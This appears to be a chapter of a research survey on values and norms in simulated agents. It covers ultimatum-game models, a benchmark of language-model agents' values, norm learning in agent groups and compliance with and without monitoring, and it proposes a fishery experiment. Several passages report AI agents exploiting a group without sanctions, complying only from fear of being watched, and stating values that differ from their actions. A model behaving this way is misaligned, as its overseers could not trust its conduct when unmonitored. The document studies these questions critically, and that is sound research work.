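Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared four kinds of simulated agent with people in the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people sometimes refuse as much as 40% of the sum.

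The human data came from five earlier studies, with 5,950 demands and replies in all. A typical session had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who kept their roles and met a new partner each round. The simulated agents were of four kinds:

- *Money learners* care only about their own earnings. They try out different demands, or different limits on what they will accept, and repeat those that have paid well.
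- *Value-driven agents* weigh wealth, which rises with their share, against fairness, which peaks at an equal split. The weights differ from agent to agent and never change.
- *Convention followers* do what they think others expect. A responder accepts any demand up to the average of those he has seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand he has seen refused and the highest he has seen accepted.
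- *Mixed groups* contain some value-driven agents and some convention followers.

Mercuur and colleagues use the word "norms" for the expectations in the third model. These expectations are closer to conventions in Montes's sense, because nobody issues them and each agent forms its own idea of them from experience.

The researchers let the agents play until their behaviour settled, then compared that behaviour with people's first-round play. The table shows the best fit for the money learners and value-driven agents, and the standard version of the convention followers.

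| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Money learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value-driven agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Convention followers | 494 | 178 | 50% |

Only the value-driven agents match people on both average demand and acceptance. Money learners keep their demands down only because responders refuse so often. Convention followers fail because, if a responder's limit is the average demand, about half of all demands exceed it. Other starting conditions could bring these agents' demands close to people's, but acceptance always settled near 50% or 100%.

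The value-driven model's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two parameters, the average difference between the two weights and the spread of that difference, and kept the one that best matched the average demand and the acceptance rate. They had also picked the most promising of three formulas for combining the values. A model this flexible can often match two numbers even if it is wrong about why people act. To keep the model simple, they also treated wealth and fairness as perfectly opposed, although they read Schwartz's findings as showing only a strong negative correlation. A stricter test would measure the players' values first and use them to predict their play. Mercuur and colleagues suggest checking the parameters against such data.

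Over ten rounds, people's demands rise slightly, while acceptance dips and then recovers. For this comparison, the researchers gave the convention followers people's first-round behaviour as a starting point. Each model then failed in a different way:

- Value-driven agents can't reproduce any change, because they don't learn.
- Convention followers match the demands in almost every round, but their acceptance rate drops to about half.
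- Money learners stay outside the human range throughout, although some of their ups and downs resemble people's.
- Mixed groups with about 10 convention followers among the 32 players stay within the human range in most rounds, but they miss the late recovery in acceptance.

No single mixture fits everything, since demands fit best when most agents follow conventions and acceptance fits best when most act on values. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable, while norms let it drift towards or away from what people do. For the fishery, this suggests that a forecast based only on the owners' values could be roughly right for the first week under a new quota but miss how the skippers adapt to one another afterwards.

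### What language-model agents value in action

In *Agent-ValueBench*, the largest test of agents' values so far, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, each with data to read and tools to use. Every task sets two values against each other without naming them. For instance, an agent planning a boat's week might have to choose between a safe route and a new fishing ground that the boat's owner would love to explore.

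For each task, the researchers prepared two model solutions, one for each value, with checkpoints that mark the difference in behaviour. Another language model then reads everything the agent did and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each item on a scoring sheet based on the checkpoints. The agent's adherence to a value is

10 × sum of (item weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of item weights)

so it runs from 0 to 10, and an agent can score well on both values. The scoring seems reliable. When three psychologists scored 100 runs with the same sheets, they agreed with the judging model in 92 cases on which value the agent had favoured, or that it had favoured neither.

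The benchmark's 28 lists of values include Schwartz's, although others consist largely of personality traits such as anxiousness. On Schwartz's ten values, the models scored highest for security (6.9), self-direction (6.8) and universalism (6.5), and lowest for hedonism (5.0), stimulation (5.0) and benevolence (5.2). Dong and colleagues stress how similar the models are. Part of that similarity may come from the tasks, because if the security checkpoints are easier to meet than the benevolence ones, every model will tend to score higher for security.

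An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.5 for conformity on a basic harness and 8.1 on another, called OpenClaw. Dong and colleagues report that changing the harness moves scores about as much as changing the model family, but they compare ranges for single values across harnesses with ranges for averages over a whole list of values across models. Averages naturally vary less. Models also differ a great deal on single values. On the basic harness, adherence to authority ranged from 2.1 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 7.8 for Grok 4.20. Even so, operators who test a fleet's agents on one harness should test them again before switching to another.

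To compare actions with answers, Dong and colleagues turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions for four of the models. They used two lists, one of moral concerns such as care and loyalty and one about the need for certainty. The same value ranked first in a model's answers and its actions in only one of eight comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked authority first in its answers and last in its actions. The format may explain some of this, since a multiple-choice question spells out the conflict and forces a choice, while an agent can partly serve both values. Still, a designer can't assume that a model's answers reveal how it will act. The comparison did not include Schwartz's values.

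Dong and colleagues tested whether owners could install their own ranking of values instead, using either a line in the prompt or a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness. They report that, out of five moral concerns, skills put an average of 3.7 in the intended position and prompts put 1.3. The 3.7 average includes only the best harness for each model. Across all seven combinations of model and harness in their appendix, skills average 2.7 and prompts average 1.0, which is also the average expected from a random order.

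The same appendix has less encouraging results for Schwartz's ten values. Skills put an average of 0.6 of the ten in the intended position, fewer than a random order would. In six of the seven combinations, the resulting order correlated negatively with the intended one. Security came first in three of them, although the instructions had put it last. The intended orders were deliberately far from each model's usual order, so a smaller change might be easier. On this evidence, though, owners can't rely on written instructions to make an agent adopt their ranking of Schwartz's values.

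### Norm-following in groups

Dong and colleagues tested agents one at a time. An agent that joins a fleet also has to learn unwritten rules, such as how far to stay from another boat's nets.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small model, Gemma-3 4B, as a newcomer into a group with two other agents that were answering difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message obeyed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble", so the newcomer couldn't know them from its training.

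Newcomers that only remembered the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even with a frontier model, Claude Sonnet. They did much better with an extra component that tries to infer the norm or imitate the others' messages, and then edits the newcomer's message to fit. One version used theory of mind to estimate what each of the other agents took the norm to be. Success still varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

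Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents irrelevant habits, such as adding a triangle or a made-up word. The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and they kept copying them even when this lost them points. Attending to which messages the group punished reduced the copying but did not stop it. In a fleet, such an agent might keep its distance from other boats' nets but also copy an old skipper's habit of fishing at the edge of the closed ground.

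A model's own habits can also override a group's norm. In *SCENE* (2026), six models took part in simulated group chats, 1,000 episodes each, and had to pick up local norms from the other members. Every model broke a norm of formal address more often than a norm of informal address, by 27 to 44 percentage points. A test of informal address alone would have made the models look excellent at following norms. In a 2024 test described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents that browse the web violated cultural and social norms more than 40% of the time.

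Other experiments let norms emerge among the agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that their results largely follow from the payoffs the experimenter has set. They show that language models can sustain norms, but not what the models care about when no payoffs are set. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" and also to be helpful to the supplier's agent receives no points for either, so which matters more depends on its training and instructions. The same would be true of most boats in the fishery.

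### Compliance from conviction and from fear

All of these group tests measure whether an agent complies. That says little about whether the norm agrees with its values. In Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, a formula for an agent's reasons to follow a rule makes the difficulty exact. In its simplest form, it is

score = ω × c − ρ × λ × (1 − c)

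where c is the degree of compliance from 0 to 1, ω is the weight the agent gives to complying, ρ is how much a sanction would hurt it, and λ is the chance that someone is monitoring. Rearranging gives

score = (ω + ρ × λ) × c − ρ × λ

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's choice depends only on the sum ω + ρλ. Suppose one skipper's agent believes in the quota (ω = 0.6) and is indifferent to fines (ρ = 0), while another doesn't care about the quota (ω = 0) but dreads fines (ρ = 1.2). If patrols are out half the time (λ = 0.5), the sum is 0.6 for both, so they behave identically and an observer can't tell them apart by their catches. If the fleet announces a week without patrols, the first agent's sum stays at 0.6 and the second's falls to zero.

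Tests rarely include such a week. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note that earlier simulations compared societies with and without enforcement but did not withdraw it partway through. Agents can also reveal their attitude by choosing between sets of rules. In a 2025 experiment that Yehia and colleagues describe, reasoning models chose a group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group that punished free-riders and cooperated. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) uses a third method, comparing what ten agents under social pressure say in public with what they write in a private monologue. This can expose reluctant compliance if the monologue is candid.

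Breaking a norm is equally ambiguous. Yehia and colleagues built agents that may break a traffic rule only if obeying it would cause real harm, the violation is minimal and no lawful alternative exists. In simulated fires, the agents broke the rule that blocked their escape, followed the other rules, and complied fully again once the fire was out. A count of violations would rank them below an agent that waits at a red light as the fire approaches. The researchers wrote these conditions into the agents' instructions, so the result shows that models can apply them, but not that they would show the same restraint without being told to. The agents also obeyed a traffic officer even when they judged a violation fully legitimate. In the fishery, such an agent might not rescue a drifting crew if the harbour master told it to stay out.

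### Evidence from use

None of the value-based normative systems described so far has evidence from use outside the laboratory. Some studies draw on real opinions, such as Dutch residents' views on energy, but no participant had to live under norms that a program selected. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec are in use, but to guide each model's conduct, not to choose norms for a society of agents.

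Two reviews suggest that this gap is typical of the wider field. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) examines 172 papers found through a search that ended in November 2023, and describes the field as mostly new methods and proposals for how to think about the problem. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 200 publications with a focus on groups of language-model agents, and finds that most research is about theory or algorithms, with little attention to particular applications.

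### A test that would separate the four views

Researchers have tested each approach on its own tasks with its own measures, so the results can't show which works best. A fair comparison would need one task and a measure that none of the designs supplies. The fishery could serve. Groups of five people would each own a simulated boat and earn real money from its catch. Beforehand, they would fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and compare pairs of recorded seasons by equality, protection of nature and other values. Each group would then go through the same season under four designs, in random order:

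1. A program searches for the quotas, turns and fines that score best on formulas written by a designer.
2. The designer states which values each candidate norm promotes or demotes, and a solver selects the norms.
3. The fleet has a plain quota with a fine, and each agent weighs its owner's values when it decides whether to comply.
4. The program searches as in the first design, but with scores learned from the owners' comparisons.

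Outside the third design, the agents would care only about income. A control season with the plain quota and the same income-seeking agents would show what the agents' values add. The first and fourth designs would differ only in where the meaning of each value comes from. The season should also include situations on which the four views make different predictions:

| Situation | Design it should favour | Result that would count against that design |
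|---|---|---|
| The quota works only with a fine behind it | Search with written formulas | The solver's norms protect the fish equally well |
| One candidate norm confiscates the newest boat | Designer's statements | The search rejects confiscation too |
| Patrols stop for an announced week, and a boat drifts into the closed ground | Values in agents' decisions | Agents overfish, or ignore the boat, as often as in the control season |
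| Owners think equality means equal time at the spot, but the designer's formula measures income | Learned values | Owners find the first design's seasons just as equal |

The main measure would be the owners' judgement. Without knowing which design had produced which season, they would say which season they preferred and which served each value better. If one design really wins 65% of such comparisons against another, about 85 groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers should also record how many hours the owners and the designer spent on each design, because a small advantage may not justify a table with thousands of entries or weeks of questions.
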